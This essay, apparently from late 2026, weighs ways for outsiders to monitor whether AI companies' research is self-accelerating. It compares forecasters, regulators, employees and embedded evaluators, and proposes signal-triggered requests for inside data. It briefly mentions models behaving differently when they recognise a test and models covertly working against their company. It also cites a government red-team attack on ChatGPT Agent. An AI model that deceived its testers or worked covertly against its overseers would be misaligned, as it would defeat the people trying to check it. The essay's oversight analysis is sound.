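Metaculus is a website where thousands of people post probabilities for future events and see how accurate they were. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Neither has inside information, but both can update a probability within days of new evidence, and they record what people believed before the outcome was known.

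For monitoring, a question has to resolve soon, from a source named in advance, and its answer should differ between the three states. For example:

- How many research jobs will Google DeepMind list on 1 March 2027?
- Will Anthropic report by 1 July 2027 that Claude leads more than half of its AI research and development?
- Will an inside assessment published by the end of 2027 find that any company's pace has doubled again since October 2026?

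The job question resolves quickly but provides little evidence about acceleration. The question about a second doubling comes closest to measuring the onset of acceleration, but it can't be resolved without access to information inside the AI companies.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, because a probability alone rarely tells decision-makers what to do. Conditional questions could also give analysts a likelihood ratio for each signal, which they currently lack. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that an inside assessment will find a second doubling at a company, but 45% if the company makes two more releases above trend. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.82, which implies that the forecasters give the releases a likelihood ratio of 1.9. An analyst could compare this with her own ratio for releases, then score the forecasters once the assessment came out. She shouldn't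 use the forecast as another signal, because that would count the same news twice.

Forecasters have a short record on AI, and so far they have mostly expected too little progress. In its 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of AGI based on capability thresholds, such as those on Metaculus, moved from about 50 years away to about five. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

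If a panel of forecasters has underestimated progress on benchmarks, analysts should be wary of using its estimates to argue that a faster pace is normal. But they shouldn't simply adjust its forecasts upward, because forecasters who have been surprised may overcorrect, as intelligence analysts did over Iraq.

### Governments

Governments are the only outside monitors that can force a company to answer, but they have rarely used that power to ask about research automation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, works through voluntary agreements, as does the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that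 worked about half the time. This shows that CAISI has technical skill, but testing a product for flaws doesn't show how the company does its research.

The US government could demand more information. Toner and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require reports on large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

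The laws aimed at frontier AI companies cover internal use unevenly.

| Law | What a company has to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models, and answer requests from the EU AI Office, which can fine it | May not reach models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Sets no figures to report on automation or the pace of research |
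| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Sets no figures to report on automation or the pace of research |

California's law comes closest, requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another agreed schedule. But the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company whose research had doubled in speed could decide that the speedup posed no such risk and leave it out. The public also can't read the summaries.

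Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not cover internal use of models outside the EU, and most frontier companies do their research in the United States. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal research or don't specify what companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures on the pace of progress, the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, and how they divide R&D spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

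Securities law has also produced information, almost by accident. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a company reason to disclose bad news before it sells shares. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. That is close to what outsiders want to know, but most AI companies are not about to sell shares.

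Litigation is another option. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says show a "loss of control". The state can use the case to demand internal records. But lawsuits take years and concern past harm, so they are a poor way to learn how fast research is going now.

Intelligence agencies could monitor companies outside the reach of domestic law. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider collecting information on automation at foreign companies, especially those that don't take part in voluntary disclosure. The agencies can intercept communications and recruit sources, but they can rarely publish what they find, so other analysts couldn't check it for errors like those the agencies made about the Soviet bomb and Iraq's weapons.

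### Employees

An employee can see things that no outside signal shows, such as which model colleagues switched to last month. In *How useful is the information you get* (Buck and Anders), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research guesses that working inside a frontier company would help him as much as getting everything he would otherwise learn about AI from public sources and rumour 2.5 months early. Staff he asked gave a similar median. He also thinks that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

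Shlegeris often talks to company staff, so the gap is probably wider for a civil servant or a journalist. He was also considering everything useful for making AI go well, and he ranked knowledge of safety techniques above early knowledge of what models can do. Someone who cares only about the pace of research might value inside information more, as METR's use of unreleased models suggests.

He adds that the advantage could grow as progress speeds up. On the central curve for the feedback loop, a 2.5-month lead at the start of full automation covers a little under three months of progress at the original pace. Fifteen months later, the same lead covers about 14 months of progress at that pace. The lead itself might also lengthen if the company held back its best model.

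Employees have reasons to stay quiet, including confidentiality agreements, shares in the company and loyalty to colleagues. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, and automating research is legal. SB 53 goes further by protecting some staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew only that progress had tripled might not be sure this qualified.

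thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they may make other staff hesitate to talk to outsiders, including evaluators the company has invited.

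Employees can also misjudge their own situation. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Yet the pace of progress had only doubled. Staff can report facts, such as when they got a model or whether they still write code, more reliably than they can estimate their own productivity.

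An outside group could ask researchers for such facts in a regular anonymous survey. Toner and colleagues list researchers' impressions as one of only three indicators that are both especially valuable and especially easy to collect. If only a dozen people on a team answered, the company might guess who they were, so the group would have to combine results from several teams before publishing.

### Embedded evaluators

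The newest candidates are outside experts who work inside a company for weeks or months. Companies used to have outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers, because a company may use a model internally long before then. The delay would also hide an acceleration in research. Tests of a finished model can't show how well the company monitors its models, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

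Companies' own accounts are not enough for this monitoring. Alan Chan, lead author of the September paper on the intelligence explosion, told reporters that month, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

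Anthropic moved first. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms:

- Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
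- They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.
- Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can criticise those in public without revealing what they hide.

Evaluators judging the pace of research benefit from knowing a model's architecture, because faster progress may come from a better architecture rather than from automation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects also can't see the METR team's material.

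Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November, is more limited. It signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi sets out what each will do:

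| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour by a model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment only provisionally agreed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about models used only internally |
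| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The four will study whether models behave as intended, which is a reasonable priority after the Hugging Face attack. But none of them was asked to measure how fast OpenAI's research is going or how much of it AI does, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's own figures as much as before.

Outside assessors also have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation.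 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo will publish two reports. It can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. That is a useful safeguard, although readers wouldn't learn what the employee had told Apollo.

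Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic, like OpenAI, picks its evaluators and can decide not to renew the arrangement. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, as models for supervising AI companies. Both agencies send government staff whom the companies they supervise can't choose or dismiss.

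Evaluators may also lack influence. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before its agreement with OpenAI, that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little effect on decisions. It proposed building each assessment around specific developer claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. METR's work on pace began in a similar way. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic invited METR to examine the company's August claim that its models had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

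The table compares the candidates, including what might bias each of them.

| Candidate | What they can see | How often they report | What they can compel | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Public data on compute, data centres and released models | Often, though estimates of compute use can be months late | Nothing | Paid work for OpenAI |
| METR, from outside | Released models and what companies choose to share | A few major reports a year | Nothing | Needs companies' goodwill |
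| AI Futures Project | Public data and contacts in the industry | Occasional updates | Nothing | Known for predicting a fast feedback loop |
| Forecasters | Public data | Within days of new evidence | Nothing | Recent estimates too low |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies let them test | Irregularly, partly in private | Nothing under the voluntary agreements | Need companies' cooperation |
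| EU AI Office | Documents about models sold in the EU | As cases arise | Documents and access to models, with fines | May overlook research done abroad |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks, incident reports and, in California, summaries on internal use | Quarterly in California | The reports their laws specify | Rely on companies' own risk assessments |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign companies' secrets, if collection succeeds | Continuously, but in secret | Nothing from foreign companies | May see threats where there are none, or miss what they don't expect |
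| Employees | Their own company's tools and models | Rarely | Nothing | Shares, loyalty and fear of dismissal |
| METR inside Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not model architecture | When an assessment is finished | Only what the agreement allows | The company chose the evaluator |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | One or two reports each | Only what the agreement allows | The company chose the evaluators and their subjects |

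### Using outside signals to request inside data

Nobody in the table has both good access and the power to keep it, and the people with the best access cover only one or two companies. A possible solution is to use cheap outside signals to decide when to ask for expensive inside data. The arrangement could work like this:

1. Before any alarm, each company agrees with an evaluator on a short list of figures, a deadline for supplying them and what the evaluator may publish. A government could make this a legal duty.
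2. An independent analyst reviews the outside signals every quarter and publishes a probability that the company is self-accelerating, with the likelihood ratios behind it.
3. If the probability passes 25%, the "Question" level on the scale of alerts, the evaluator requests the figures. The company has two weeks to answer.
4. The evaluator checks the answers against internal records, for instance by comparing the reported compute for agents with the logs of the machines that ran them. This takes about four weeks.
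5. The evaluator publishes whether the records support the alarm, contradict it or leave the matter open, and says which redactions affect the conclusion.
6. The analyst updates the probability and corrects any likelihood ratio that the figures show to be wrong.

Three kinds of data would cover most of what outside signals miss: the share of research compute that runs agents, the benchmark scores of every recent model (including unreleased ones), and the date staff began using each model. Some of this is already public for one company, Anthropic. The Indian Express reports the code names of its three unreleased models and the months in which it finished training them.

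An inside check would shift the probability far more than another outside signal. If, as before, the check confirms 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones, a positive result would raise a probability of 27% to about 86%, and a negative result would lower it to about 7%. In the earlier example, a second outside signal that shares the first one's errors raised it to only 39%.

Signing the agreement in advance allows a faster check. On the central curve, an analyst who learns of a doubled pace five months late raises the alarm at month 15. If the answer and the check take six weeks, the result comes at about month 16.5, when the pace is nearly six times its starting value. An investigation as long as METR's would finish a month later, when the pace is eight times its starting value. Negotiating access would add further delay. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that annual assessments would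 be too slow if powerful capabilities arrive in the next few years.

If a company refuses, the analyst should treat the refusal like any other signal, with its own likelihood ratio. If 60% of self-accelerating companies and 40% of others would refuse, a refusal raises the probability that the company is self-accelerating from 27% to about 36%. That increase justifies a public complaint or a formal request from a regulator, but it doesn't show that the company has something to hide.

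Evaluators should also make some requests at random, for example of one company each quarter. If they asked only after an alarm, nobody would learn how often the outside signals missed something. Tax authorities audit some returns at random for the same reason. Random requests would also give companies less reason to avoid producing the signals that trigger a request, and would slowly build the record analysts need to estimate likelihood ratios.

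A company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already reached it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken steps by that point to monitor its internal development and make its AI harder to steal, so if Cotra is right, those steps should already be in place.

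### Objections and replies

Companies will object that publishing the three figures could expose commercial secrets and help others go faster, the reasons McCandlish gave for the redactions in METR's report. Those are good reasons to keep methods secret, but weaker reasons to withhold the figures, which show amounts and speed but not methods. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic let METR publish its estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share in it, perhaps 80%.

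A company could still give the evaluator the exact figures and the public only the verdict. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would be too coarse for an early warning. If one company's pace rose fourfold while four others stayed the same, the average would rise only 1.6-fold, and nobody outside would know which company to question.

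Legal duties might also make companies say less. At the CSET workshop, some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict rules could give lawyers more control over what companies share, and that outdated requirements would be hard to change. They suggest keeping softer methods, such as informal requests and invited testimony, wherever possible.

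A narrow duty would reduce this problem. If the law required companies to report only a few figures and let a regulator revise the list every year, engineers could still talk freely about everything else. Informal sharing also has a drawback missing from the objection, which is that it depends on the company's willingness to continue. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed two months later were much narrower. According to thezvi, Mikita Balesni, a researcher who had left OpenAI, described outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

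Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. A request for figures is harder to abuse than an order to stop research, particularly if an independent analyst sets the trigger and the same threshold applies to every company. Officials could still easily leak a company's figures to a favoured rival, which is a reason for evaluators rather than ministries to hold the raw data.

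The hardest objection is that American and European evaluators can't demand records from a company in China that doesn't sell in their markets, and contacts at Western companies wouldn't help much. Buck and Anders recall that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people expected, apparently including staff at US AI companies. Outsiders can at least download and test Chinese models whose weights are public, and satellites can photograph data centres anywhere. But public models may lag further behind internal ones as automation advances.

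Chan and colleagues propose that countries share incident reports and agree on norms for reporting early-warning indicators. Until such an agreement exists, a 27% probability for a foreign company would have to stay near 27%, because nobody could ask the questions whose answers would raise it to 86% or lower it to 7%.
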